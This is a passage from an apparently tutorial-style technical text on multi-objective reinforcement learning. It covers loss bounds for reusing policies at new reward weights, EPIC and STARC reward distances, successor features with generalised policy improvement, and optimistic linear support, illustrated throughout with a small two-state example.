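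At x = 0.4, the optimal value is 7 and no policy has a negative value, so no policy can lose more than 7, and the bounds of 8 and 11.3 are uninformative. The largest possible loss is 2, because the worst policy, (a,d), is worth 5.

We can get much tighter bounds by using the policy's optimality region. The policy (b,d) is optimal up to x = 1/3, so we can take w′ to be the weights at that breakpoint instead of the training weights. The first bound then falls to 1, which is the exact loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound falls to 1.05 and the last one to 3.8. Finding the breakpoint takes only the stored policy's successor features, so we don't need to solve the MDP at the new weights.

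### When the bounds are exact

The first inequality holds with equality when the policy for w is also optimal at w′. The two policies must then tie at w′, and training must have returned the one that is worse at w.

All three bounds can be exact, as in a process with one state, a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions with features (1,−1) and (−1,1). The actions' value vectors are (10,−10) and (−10,10). At x = 0.5, both actions are worth 0, and suppose training returns the second. At x = 0.6, the first action is worth 2 and the second −2, so the loss is 4. The first bound is (0.1,−0.1)·(20,−20) = 4. The other two also equal 4, because the change in weights points in the same direction as the difference between the value vectors, and every step has a feature vector of length φ_max = √2. The last bound is 2 × √2 × 0.1√2/0.1 = 4, so no general bound that uses only φ_max, γ and ‖w − w′‖ can have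 a constant smaller than 2.

If the policy had been trained at x = 0.4 instead, the loss at 0.6 would still be 4, but the first bound would be 8. The breakpoint at 0.5 is halfway between the two weights, so each weight's optimal policy loses the same amount when used at the other weight. In the two-state example, the breakpoint at 1/3 is two-thirds of the way from 0.2 to 0.4, and the loss is one-third of the first bound.

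### Which distance to use

Some changes to the weights, such as rescaling, can make ‖w − w′‖ large without changing which policies are optimal. Doubling every weight can make the last bound large even though the loss is zero.

The policy π′ is optimal at αw′ for every positive α, so every bound still holds with αw′ in place of w′, and we can choose α to remove the effect of scale. We keep w fixed because it sets the units in which we measure the loss. The best α makes w − αw′ perpendicular to w′, which reduces the distance to ‖w‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. If θ is 90° or more, the distance cannot go below ‖w‖. For the move from 0.2 to 0.4, rescaling reduces the distance from 0.283 to 0.243 and the last bound from 11.3 to 9.7.

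The other change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that these terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

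Suppose we add a third feature of this kind to the two-state example, with Φ equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The feature is −1 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, and its discounted total is −0.5 under every policy. If its weight rises from 0 to 10 while x moves from 0.2 to 0.4, the loss is still 1 and the first bound is still 3, because the third components of the value vectors cancel. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound rises to 112 and the last bound to about 439.

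A method from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, removes shaping. They call it value-adjusted levelling, and it applies to each reward feature separately. The steps are:

1. Choose any fixed policy μ, such as one that picks actions at random.
2. Compute its value vector ψ^μ(s) from each state and its successor features ψ^μ(s,a).
3. Replace φ(s,a) with C(s,a) = ψ^μ(s,a) − ψ^μ(s).
4. Recompute φ_max or δ from these new features.

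The replacement is shaping with potential ψ^μ, so it changes every policy's value by the same amount and does not change the loss. A feature that consists entirely of shaping becomes zero in every state, so we can drop its weight from the distance.

With a random μ, the new features in the two-state example are ±(0.5,−0.5) in state 1 and ±(1,−0.5) in state 2, so the largest norm falls from 2 to 1.12. This reduction and the correction for scale together lower the last bound from 11.3 to 5.4. If the reference policy μ were (b,d) instead, the largest norm would rise from 2 to 2.24.

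### Distances between reward functions

The same difficulty arises when researchers learn a reward function from human data and want to know how far it is from the true one. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes shaping by adding and subtracting average rewards over random states and actions. For example, raising Φ(s) lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s, which EPIC subtracts. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1 and does not change if either reward is shaped or multiplied by a positive constant.

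For finite states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss under reward R from using a policy that is optimal for another reward is at most

16K‖R‖₂ D/(1−γ),

where D is the EPIC distance. The constant K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under either optimal policy, at any time step, as under the coverage distribution. A uniform coverage distribution always satisfies this with K no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions. In the two-state example, K = 4 is enough, but 16K/(1−γ) is then 640, so the distance must be tiny before the bound is informative. A second theorem extends the result to continuous spaces with smooth rewards.

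EPIC is designed to ignore the dynamics, so the result applies even to environments that nobody has tested. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards on a small grid, with an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them, that have the same optimal policy if moves are reliable but different ones if the agent can slip. However, EPIC gives no lower bound on the loss. If actions don't affect anything that earns reward, all policies are equally good and the loss is zero for any pair of rewards, so no distance that ignores the dynamics can give such a bound.

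Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, also criticise EPIC's bound because its factor ‖R‖₂ can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same value. The bound may then allow a loss as large as the whole difference between those policies. Shaping, for example, can inflate ‖R‖₂ without changing the difference in value between any two policies. They also prove that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

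Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance removes from each reward both shaping and any differences that average out over the next state, divides the result by its size, and measures how far apart the two results are. Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds, relative to the range between the best and worst policy values under the first reward:

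- If the second reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to it loses at most a constant times the range times the distance.
- For any two rewards, some such switch loses at least another constant times the range times the distance.

The upper bound applies to switching between any two policies, including from an optimal policy for one reward to an optimal policy for the other. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. The constants depend on the environment and the chosen distance, so the theorems alone do not give a number for the loss.

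The two-state example shows why the standardisation helps. The weight vectors at x = 0.6 and 0.9 are farther apart than those at 0.2 and 0.4, but the loss from reuse is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The STARC distance, computed with value-adjusted levelling and the Euclidean norm, is also smaller for the first pair, at 0.19 compared with 1.27, out of a maximum of 2.

The distance of 0.19 also shows that the lower bound concerns a broader kind of loss than the loss from reusing an optimal policy. The policy (a,c) is optimal at both x = 0.6 and x = 0.9, so reusing it causes no loss. But a mixture that runs (a,c) with probability 0.75 and (b,d) otherwise is worth more than (b,c) at x = 0.9 and less at x = 0.6. Someone who chooses the mixture over (b,c) because of its value at x = 0.9 would lose 0.25 at x = 0.6. A small STARC distance is therefore sufficient but not necessary for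 a small loss from reusing an optimal policy.

In experiments on random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. EPIC distances had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss from reusing optimal policies, compared with 0.856 for the STARC distance built with the same norm. DARD, an earlier method that accounts for the dynamics, reached 0.782. They also show that DARD can give a positive distance between rewards that differ only on impossible transitions.

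Distances estimated from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is 0. They attribute this to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute differences. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, so they are suitable for ranking but too unreliable to use in a bound.

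### Policies that are only approximately optimal

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. Suppose π′ is within ε of optimal at w′, so that w′·ψ_w′ ≥ V*(w′) − ε. The term we dropped in deriving the central inequality, w′·(ψ_w − ψ_w′), can then be as large as ε instead of at most zero, which gives

loss ≤ (w − w′)·(ψ_w − ψ_w′) + ε.

The same ε carries over to every weaker bound. If we rescale w′ by α, it becomes αε.

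An error in the action values can increase the loss much more than an error of the same size in the policy's value. If every estimated action value is within ε of its true value and the agent picks actions from the estimates, Barreto and colleagues' bound on the loss grows by 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 in the action values may therefore add 1 to the loss, because the agent can make a slightly wrong choice at every step.

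The reward may also not be a weighted sum of the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) handles this by choosing weights w whose reward is close to the true one. If the largest error in this approximation is η, the bound becomes 2(η + δ + ε)/(1−γ), where δ is the largest change in the reward between w′ and w, and ε is the error in the action values. The same result covers several stored policies, with δ measured from the nearest one. If a policy was trained at exactly w, δ is zero and the η term remains.

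### How the bounds mislead

A bound based on distance is informative only if it is lower than a limit that holds for the loss of any policy. Setting w′ to zero in the bound 2δ/(1−γ) gives such a limit, because every policy is optimal when all weights are zero. In the two-state example at x = 0.4, after removing shaping with a random μ, this limit is 2, which is exactly the gap between the best and worst policies.

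**Unscaled objectives.** Suppose objective 1 is recorded in units ten times smaller, so that its features are ten times larger and its weight is ten times smaller. The rewards don't change, but φ_max rises from 2 to 20 and the last bound rises from 11.3 to 80. The bound 2δ/(1−γ) stays at 8 because it depends only on the rewards. A large gap between these two bounds suggests that the objectives are poorly scaled.

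Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the last bound by ten. In the two-state example, every policy's value also grows tenfold, so the bound is as informative as before. But if a task ends after two steps, its values barely change, while the bound still allows for 100 steps' worth of reward. Replacing 1/(1−γ) with the largest possible discounted number of steps, here 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, corrects this. If the bound grows with γ while measured returns stay flat, that suggests the bound needs this correction.

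A state with unusually large features can determine φ_max even if policies rarely visit it. If the two-state example had an extra state with features (100,0), the last bound would rise to 566, even if no policy could make more than 0.001 discounted visits to that state. We can bound the extra state's contribution separately. Its reward changes by 20 between the two weights, and the two policies' visits to it differ by at most 0.002 in total, so it adds at most 0.04 to the bound of 8 for the other states.

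Ignoring a reward difference at a state is safe only if no policy can visit that state often. It is not enough that the stored policy or the data rarely reaches it. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a maze-task reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one rarely visited location, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Measured over random exploration, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than half that of a learned reward that produced good policies. Yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 when measured over a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which reached the location more often.

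## Combining stored policies for a new weight

Training at several weight vectors produces several policies to choose from for a new weight vector. Their successor features can be used to compare them in every state, and sometimes to build a policy that is better than any of them.

### Storing and evaluating a library

Barreto and colleagues point out that any method that learns action values can also learn successor features, because the feature vector takes the place of the reward. They present successor features as an extension of Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which records how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Successor features replace the per-state counts with one total per objective.

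The procedure has three steps:

1. After training each policy π_i, compute or learn ψ^π_i(s,a) for every state and action, and store it.
2. When new weights w arrive, take the inner products Q_i(s,a) = w·ψ^π_i(s,a). Each is the value, at the new weights, of taking action a in state s and following π_i from then on.
3. Choose actions by the set-max rule or by generalised policy improvement (GPI).

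The set-max rule picks the policy with the highest value w·ψ^π_i, averaged over start states, and follows it throughout. Mehta and colleagues chose their starting policy this way. GPI compares the policies again in every state and takes the action a with the largest max_i Q_i(s,a).

Set-max needs only the policies and one value vector for each. GPI needs a vector for every combination of policy, state and action, and has to evaluate the whole library at every step.

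In the two-state example, suppose the library holds (b,d) and (a,c), and the new weight is x = 0.4. The table gives each action's successor features, followed by a colon and their value at the new weight.

| State and action | Then follow (b,d) | Then follow (a,c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a | (1, 9): 5.80 | (14.74, 0): 5.89 |
| 1, b | (0, 10): 6.00 | (13.74, 1): 6.09 |
| 2, c | (2, 9): 6.20 | (15.26, 0): 6.11 |
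| 2, d | (0, 10): 6.00 | (13.26, 1): 5.91 |

Both stored policies are worth 6, so set-max earns 6 whichever it follows. In state 1 the largest entry is 6.09, for taking action b and then following (a,c). In state 2 it is 6.20, for taking action c and then following (b,d). GPI therefore follows (b,c), which is not in the library but is worth 7 and is optimal at x = 0.4.

The example is easy for GPI because no action affects the next state. Looking one step ahead is therefore enough, and GPI would find (b,c) from either stored policy alone.

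### Why GPI does at least as well as every stored policy

Barreto and colleagues proved that if every estimated action value is within ε of the true one, the GPI policy satisfies

Q^GPI(s,a) ≥ max_i Q_i(s,a) − 2ε/(1−γ)

for every state and action.

Take exact values first. Let M₀(s,a) = max_i Q_i(s,a), which is the value of taking a and then following the best stored policy. Let M_n(s,a) be the value if GPI makes the next n choices after a, and a stored policy takes over only after that. Writing r for the reward w·φ, we have for every stored policy π_i

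M₁(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b M₀(s′,b)
≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Q_i(s′,π_i(s′)) = Q_i(s,a).

The first line holds because GPI chooses the action b that maximises M₀. The second holds because the maximum is at least as large as the value of π_i's own action. So M₁ ≥ M₀. If GPI makes one more choice, the same comparison applies one step later and gives M₂ ≥ M₁, and so on. As n grows, M_n approaches Q^GPI, because discounting shrinks the stored policy's contribution after step n. Therefore Q^GPI ≥ M₀.

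If the estimated values GPI uses can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, the true M₀ of the action it chooses can be up to 2ε below the best. After action a, the first GPI choice therefore loses at most 2γε and the second at most 2γ²ε, and the total loss stays below 2ε/(1−γ). If GPI also chooses a, that choice can lose another 2ε, and the bound on the total is exactly 2ε/(1−γ).

The full penalty can occur. For example, a process with one state and γ = 0.9 has one action that gives a reward of 0.1 and another that gives none. The stored policy always takes the rewarded action and has value 1. The two action values are 1 and 0.9, so errors of just over 0.05 can reverse their order. GPI then takes the unrewarded action forever and loses 1, which is 2 × 0.05/(1 − γ).

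The guarantee holds at every weight vector. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), states it only for new weights that are linear combinations of the training weights, but the proof doesn't use this condition. It uses only the values of the stored policies at the new weights, which can be computed from the successor features whenever the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

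### A bound from the nearest training weight

The theorem compares GPI with the library, which may be poor. To compare it with the optimum, Barreto and colleagues assume that each stored policy π_j is optimal for its own training weights w_j. Their second theorem then gives

loss ≤ 2(φ_max min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)/(1−γ).

The proof adds two bounds. GPI loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) relative to any stored policy π_j. By the bound for a single reused policy, π_j loses at most 2φ_max‖w − w_j‖/(1−γ) relative to the optimal policy for w. Choosing the w_j nearest to w then gives the theorem.

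Suppose (b,d) was trained at x = 0.2 and (a,c) at x = 0.9. The training weight nearest to x = 0.4 is 0.2. With exact successor features, the bound on the loss at x = 0.4 is 11.3, but the actual loss is zero. The bound would be the same if the library held only (b,d), because its proof uses only that GPI is no worse than the policy trained at the nearest weight and doesn't account for any improvement from combining several policies. Tighter guarantees require an upper bound on V*(w), which also helps in choosing the policies to store.

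### When GPI misses the optimum

GPI values each action as if a single stored policy would make every later choice, so it can miss a good plan that follows one stored policy and then another.

In an example task with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent starts in state A. It can leave, which gives the features (5,5) and ends the task, or continue, which gives (0,0) and leads to state B. In B, action g gives (10,0) and action h gives (0,1), and both lead to state C. In C, g gives (1,0) and h gives (0,10), and both end the task.

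A policy trained at x = 1 goes on from state A and takes g twice, for a value vector of (9.81, 0). A policy trained at x = 0 goes on and takes h twice, for (0, 9). At x = 0.5 these are worth 4.905 and 4.5, so going on appears to be worth at most 4.905, and GPI chooses to leave, which is worth 5. The best plan is to go on, take g in B and then h in C, which is worth 8.55. GPI would choose both actions if it reached B, but it leaves in A because neither stored policy would carry out the whole plan.

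A proposition in Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022), *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, helps to check for this. The GPI policy is optimal if its action values equal the library's best values for every state and action. Here they differ, because going on and then following GPI is worth 8.55 rather than 4.905. A difference doesn't prove that GPI has missed a better plan, since the values also differ in the two-state example, but it makes another round worth trying. We can compute the GPI policy's successor features, add them to the library and apply GPI again. In this case, the second round's policy goes on from A and follows the best plan. Each extra round requires evaluating a new policy, which takes more experience if the dynamics are unknown.

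Thakoor and colleagues avoid the second round by adding policies that switch. A switching policy starts with one stored policy, moves to the next in its sequence with a fixed probability at each step, and stays with the last. With a switching probability of 0.5, going on and then switching from the first policy to the second is worth 5.61, which beats leaving, so GPI finds the best plan. Nobody has to run or train the switching policies, but successor features are not enough to evaluate them. That takes a model for each stored policy that generates samples of the states the policy will visit. The guarantee also requires that whenever the collection contains a switching policy, it contains the policy that remains after the first switch. Thakoor and colleagues give a counterexample in which this condition is not met.

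The option keyboard gives GPI different weights in different states. In the example, using weights (1,0) in A and B and (0,1) in C produces the best plan from the same two stored policies. The choice of weights for each state has to be learned, but this is often easier than learning a policy from scratch, because the same weights can serve for many steps. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) report in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that a suitable library for this method can be smaller than a convex coverage set and still allow an optimal policy for every linear task. Plain GPI is guaranteed to be optimal at every weight if the library contains a convex coverage set, but then set-max is optimal too.

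Adding a policy can even make GPI worse. Barreto and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that GPI does at least as well as each stored policy, though they take it to mean that GPI with a larger library does at least as well as GPI with any part of it. Suppose that leaving A leads to another room, where the two stored policies would collect rewards worth 4 as seen from A. GPI goes on and earns 8.55. If we add a third policy that would collect 5 in that room and takes g in both B and C, leaving looks better than going on, 5 against 4.905, so GPI leaves and earns 5. The guaranteed minimum has risen from 4.905 to 5, but the actual return has fallen from 8.55 to 5.

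### Experiments with navigation and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues tested GPI in a simulated four-room environment. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, and on the way it could pick up 12 objects of three classes. The experimenters drew new rewards for the classes every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent stored a set of successor features for every task and learned the weights from the rewards it received.

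They compared this agent with ordinary Q-learning, which learned each task from scratch, and with probabilistic policy reuse. Policy reuse randomly picks one policy for a whole episode, favouring those with high past scores, and mixes its actions with those of the policy being learned, so it is closer to set-max than to GPI. Policy reuse earned about twice the average return of Q-learning, and the agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of policy reuse.

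Some of this advantage could come from successor features themselves, since an agent that carries them over to the next task starts with reasonable estimates instead of random ones. In a test with GPI switched off, the successor-feature agent still led policy reuse at first, but the two eventually performed equally well. The agent with GPI stayed ahead of both. This is good evidence that choosing between policies in each state matters, at least in a world where different objects lie in different places. The comparison was simplified in that all the agents knew when the task changed and each method ran with the best of several settings.

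A second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The agent trained on only four of the targets, for 200,000 steps each. Its features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the reward for each unseen target was one of the features. As training proceeded, performance also improved on the eight unseen targets, although the agent had no policy for any of them. This result depends on the choice of features, because successor features covering only the four training targets would not have contained the distances needed to evaluate the policies on the other eight.

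In a later paper, Barreto and colleagues moved the object-collecting task to a three-dimensional room, where the agent saw only camera images. They trained it on a few base tasks with positive rewards for certain objects, then froze its policies and let it learn only the weights of new tasks. It did well on the new tasks almost immediately, even when some objects carried negative rewards. Agents that learned the new tasks in full took much longer but sometimes outperformed it. A version that used GPI to act while it learned a specialised policy did best on almost all the tasks, so a combined policy can also serve as a starting point for further training.

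### Rewards that do not fit the features

So far, the new reward has been a weighted sum of known features. When no weighted sum matches the reward exactly, the bound for GPI gains the same error term as the bound for a single policy.

In their later paper, Barreto and colleagues propose using the rewards of the base tasks as features when none have been defined. If these tasks span the space of rewards, any weighted sum of the original features is also a weighted sum of the base rewards. With these features, the successor features are ordinary action values, one for each base task. The agent can learn them from the rewards it observes, instead of from an estimate of the features that keeps changing during training.

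In one experiment, the base tasks didn't span the rewards because the third and fourth types of object had the same reward in every base task. When the agent was tested on tasks where these two types had different rewards, its performance fell in some of them, but generally not by much.

A weighted sum of features fits some rewards much worse. Suppose the features record an object's colour and its shape, and a user wants orange boxes and blue triangles but not blue boxes or orange triangles. If the rewards are 1 for the wanted objects and −1 for the others, the best weighted sum gives every object 0. An agent using these weights ignores the objects, however good its stored policies are.

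Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, handle such cases by storing more information. For each policy, state and action, they learn the expected discounted number of times each possible feature vector will occur. Multiplying each number by its feature vector's reward and summing gives the policy's value for any reward that depends on the features, and GPI works as before. With discrete features, this amounts to using a separate feature for every combination, such as "orange box".

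Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested their method on 300 object-collecting tasks with random rewards for each combination of colour and shape. When a weighted sum fitted the rewards closely, with a mean error of 0.125, ordinary successor features did about as well as their method. At a mean error of 1.625, ordinary successor features earned less than half as much reward. In a driving task, where the reward peaked at certain distances from three markers, ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning without any transfer. Their method beat both when it had the true reward function, but did worse than Q-learning when it had to learn the rewards with a linear model.

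The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, which limits the method. This was not a problem in the driving task because its reward was a sum of separate functions of the three distances. The method also learned faster on single tasks, so its lead in the transfer experiments does not come entirely from better reuse.

### Recognizing failures in evaluation

The GPI theorem lets us test the successor features and weights. Before running the policy, we can compute its predicted value in a start state, max_a max_i w·ψ^π_i(s,a). If the successor features are exact and the weights fit the reward, the average discounted return is at least this value. In the two-state example at x = 0.4, the prediction averages 6.15 over the two start states, and the return is 7. If the return falls below the prediction by more than sampling error, the successor features or the weights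 are wrong.

Comparing w·φ with the reward at each step shows which. Large differences mean that the reward does not fit the features or that the weights are poorly estimated. If the differences remain large after refitting the weights on plenty of data, the features are inadequate. In the boxes-and-triangles example, the fitted weights are close to zero although the rewards are not. Adding the missing feature solves this, but the stored successor features contain no totals for it, so every policy in the library must be evaluated again.

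If w·φ matches the rewards, the error is in the successor features. We can confirm this by taking an action, following the relevant stored policy to the end, and comparing the features it collects with the stored vector. GPI is sensitive to such errors because it takes a maximum, which tends to select overestimates. If ten estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 1.5. With a hundred estimates it averages about 2.5, so a larger library can make the problem worse. With exact values, the GPI policy earns at least as much as the best stored policy at the same weights, so a lower return is a clear sign of estimation errors.

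Barreto and colleagues reduced these errors by continuing to update whichever successor features had determined the agent's action, so that acting on an overestimate led to its correction. In the robot-arm task, they also added a constant to make all the rewards positive. Otherwise, an untrained network's random initial estimates could have exceeded the true values and been selected as the maximum.

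Noisy or irrelevant features are less harmful. In the four-rooms environment, Barreto and colleagues added worthless objects of new classes, which gave the agent features unrelated to the reward, and added random noise to every feature. Each change lowered the return gradually, and the two effects were roughly additive.

A library can also fail when every estimate is correct. Barreto and colleagues describe base tasks in which picking up objects earns only negative rewards. The features cover every possible reward, but standing still is optimal in all the base tasks, so every stored policy stands still. When a new task offers positive rewards, GPI picks up an object only if a single action reaches it. Objects farther away don't affect its choice, because no stored policy would walk to them.

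The test above does not detect this failure, since the return is as high as predicted, but it can be seen in the successor features, where the component for the neglected objective is close to zero for every policy in almost every state. Another sign is that behaviour stays the same as the weight on that objective rises. Measuring how much the library is missing requires training a policy with most of the weight on that objective.

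GPI's guarantee covers only the weighted total, so the policy it returns can fall below a minimum that the user requires on one objective. Suppose the user in the two-state example needs a discounted total of at least 7 on objective 2 at x = 0.4. GPI returns (b,c), which collects only 5, although the stored policy (b,d) collects 10. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) handles such limits by adding a weight λ on the constrained quantity before applying GPI, and estimates λ from the stored policies. In simulations of a grid world and two robots, an agent using this method entered unsafe states less often than agents using other transfer methods.

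The estimate of λ depends on which policies are stored, however, and can be wrong. In the two-state example, both stored policies are worth 6 and (b,d) already meets the requirement, so the estimated λ is 0 and GPI still returns (b,c). The correct λ is 0.2, where actions c and d tie in state 2. Even with the correct λ, a fixed choice between c and d collects either 5 or 10 on objective 2. Meeting the requirement with the least loss of reward requires the random mixture of (b,c) and (b,d) from the first section, which collects 7 on average.

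## Choosing which weights to train at

A library's performance at new weights depends on which policies it holds, and each policy requires a training run. An upper bound on V*(w), computed from the weights already solved, helps in deciding whether the library is good enough at new weights or whether to train again. It also helps in choosing which weights to train at when building a library in advance.

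### Reuse or retrain

The value of a stored policy at the new weights is a lower limit on V*(w). For an upper limit, suppose the new weights are a combination of solved ones, w = α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ, with no negative coefficients. Every policy π, including the unknown best one, then satisfies

w·ψ^π = Σ αᵢ wᵢ·ψ^π ≤ Σ αᵢ V*(wᵢ),

because no policy earns more than V*(wᵢ) at wᵢ. With two objectives, this limit is the straight line between two solved points on the graph of V*. The graph is convex, so it never rises above that line. The gap between the two limits is the most that retraining could gain.

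Suppose the two-state library holds (b,d), trained at x = 0.2 and worth 8 there, and (a,c), trained at x = 0.9 and worth 13.5 there. The new weight x = 0.4 lies two-sevenths of the way from 0.2 to 0.9, so the upper limit on the optimal value at x = 0.4 is 8 × 5/7 + 13.5 × 2/7 = 9.57. Both stored policies are worth 6 there, so retraining can gain at most 3.57. The true gain is 1, and the bound based on distance to the nearest training weight is 11.3.

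Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, used this comparison to decide when to add a policy to a library. When new weights arrive, their agent solves a small linear program to find the lowest upper limit that any combination of solved weights gives. The lower limit is the highest action value that any policy in the library has at the start state. The agent trains a new policy only if the gap between them exceeds a fraction η of the lower limit.

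Nemecek and Parr tested the rule in three simulated environments. In a grid world with 12 objects, the agent began with 12 policies, each for a task that rewarded one object, and then met 1,573 tasks that mixed two to five of these. With η = 0.1, it avoided training on about two-thirds of the new tasks. In a second grid, where each type of terrain had its own penalty, η = 0.01 cut the number of stored policies by about a third. To save time, they solved every task beforehand and simulated the agent's decisions over thousands of random task orders.

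The third environment was a robot arm with 12 targets, where a neural network estimated the successor features. Raising η loosened the upper limit considerably but hardly lowered the value of the stored policies. The policies were still good, but the agent could not confirm this from the looser limit. A small gap between the limit and the policies' value is therefore a reason not to retrain, but a large gap may only mean that the nearest solved weights are far away.

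The rule can also go wrong because it divides the gap by the lower limit. For x = 0.4 in the two-state example, the gap is 56% of the lower limit. Adding 1 to every action's reward on both objectives would raise all values by 10 and reduce the ratio to 21%, but retraining would gain just as much. An absolute threshold, in the units of the loss, avoids this.

We can use optimality regions to tighten the upper limit without new training. The policy (b,d) is optimal up to x = 1/3, where its value is 6⅔, and (a,c) is optimal from x = 1/2, where its value is 7.5. Interpolating between these two points gives an upper limit of 7 at x = 0.4. The GPI policy built from the same library also has a value of 7 there, so the gap is zero and retraining is unnecessary.

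### New weights outside the solved range

Interpolation gives no limit if the new weights are not a combination of solved ones with non-negative coefficients. Kim, Park and Kim, in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the limit to negative coefficients. A solved weight with a negative coefficient lowers the total by more when the policy does well there, so the upper limit needs a floor Cᵢ, a value that no policy can fall below at wᵢ. The limit is then

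Σ max(αᵢV*(wᵢ), αᵢCᵢ).

The lowest possible reward at wᵢ, divided by 1−γ, always works as a floor.

In the two-state example, suppose the new weight is x = 0.1, outside the range from 0.2 to 0.9. The coefficients are 8/7 for x = 0.2 and −1/7 for x = 0.9. The lowest reward at x = 0.9 is 0.1, so the floor is 1 and the upper limit is 8 × 8/7 − 1/7 = 9. The policy (b,d) earns 9 at x = 0.1, which proves that it is still optimal. But a floor based on the lowest reward can be much too low. If one extra action gave a reward of −10 at x = 0.9, the floor would drop to −100 and the limit would rise to 23.4, even if no sensible policy would take that action.

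Kim and colleagues used the limits to correct the predictions of a neural network that takes any weight vector and predicts the successor features of the best policy for it. These predictions can be badly wrong for weights far from the training weights. In their method, constrained GPI, the agent moves any predicted action value outside the limits to the nearest limit, then chooses actions as usual. The network needs no further training.

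They tested it on a grid with two or four classes of objects. The network trained only on tasks that rewarded a single class. The test tasks gave each class a reward of 1 or −1, so nearly all of them lay outside the range that ordinary interpolation covers. The upper limit changed 43% of the highest action values with two classes and 47% with four, and the two limits together changed about a fifth of the agent's actions. Constrained GPI scored clearly higher than ordinary GPI with the same networks. It also did better in a three-dimensional room where the agent had to reach goals in new places, although scores stayed low when the agent had trained only on nearby goals and had to reach distant ones.

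The limits are only as reliable as the successor features at the solved weights. The theorems in both papers include terms for errors in these features, but Nemecek and Parr omitted the terms when deciding whether to train, and Kim and colleagues suggest ignoring them when the errors are small.

### Covering the weights with a grid

The simplest way to build a library in advance is to train at evenly spaced weights, close enough together that the bound of Barreto and colleagues guarantees a small loss everywhere. In the two-state example, this bound is 40 times the distance to the nearest training weight, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 requires every weight vector to lie within 0.0125 of a training weight. The weight vectors from x = 0 to x = 1 form a line of length √2. Each policy covers 0.025 of it, so the plan needs 57 policies, even though a library of three would contain an optimal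 policy for every weight.

The number of policies needed grows quickly with the number of objectives. Weights that sum to 1 form a line segment for two objectives, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Dividing the size of this shape by the size of the ball that one policy covers gives a minimum number of policies. The table uses the same φ_max = 2, γ = 0.9 and guaranteed loss of at most 0.5.

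| Objectives | Training weights needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 57 |
| 3 | more than 1,700 |
| 4 | more than 40,000 |
| 5 | more than 770,000 |

Halving the permitted loss doubles the number for two objectives and multiplies it by 16 for five.

Much of this training is needed because of the bound, not the grid. With interpolation, 11 training runs spaced 0.1 apart from x = 0 to x = 1 are enough to guarantee a loss of at most 1/3 in the two-state example. The largest gap between the interpolated line and the best stored policy is at x = 1/3, where the line between the solved points at 0.3 and 0.4 has height 7 and the policy is worth 6⅔. Between most neighbouring points the gap is zero because the same policy is optimal at both. A fixed grid wastes training runs on these intervals, so choosing each new training point based on the results so far is more efficient.

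### Optimistic linear support

Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015) used an algorithm of this kind, called optimistic linear support, to find convex coverage sets. It trains next at the weights where the gap between the two limits is largest. It only has to consider corner weights, which are those where one objective has all the weight or where the best stored policy changes.

The loss of the set-max policy is largest at a corner weight because the value of the best stored policy is linear between corners, while V* is convex. Their difference is therefore convex, and a convex function on a region with flat sides is largest at one of the region's corners. If the loss is zero at all the corners, it is zero at every weight.

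The algorithm has five steps:

1. Put the extreme weights in a queue, ahead of everything else.
2. Take the weight with the highest priority, solve the MDP there and compute the new policy's value vector.
3. If the value vector is new, store the policy. Remove from the queue any corner where the new policy beats the library, since it is no longer a corner, and find the new corners.
4. For each new corner, compute the upper limit and subtract the value of the best stored policy. This gap is the corner's priority.
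5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, or until no remaining gap is larger than the loss the user will accept.

In the two-state example, the run goes as follows.

| Weight x | Best stored value | Upper limit | Gap | Result of training |
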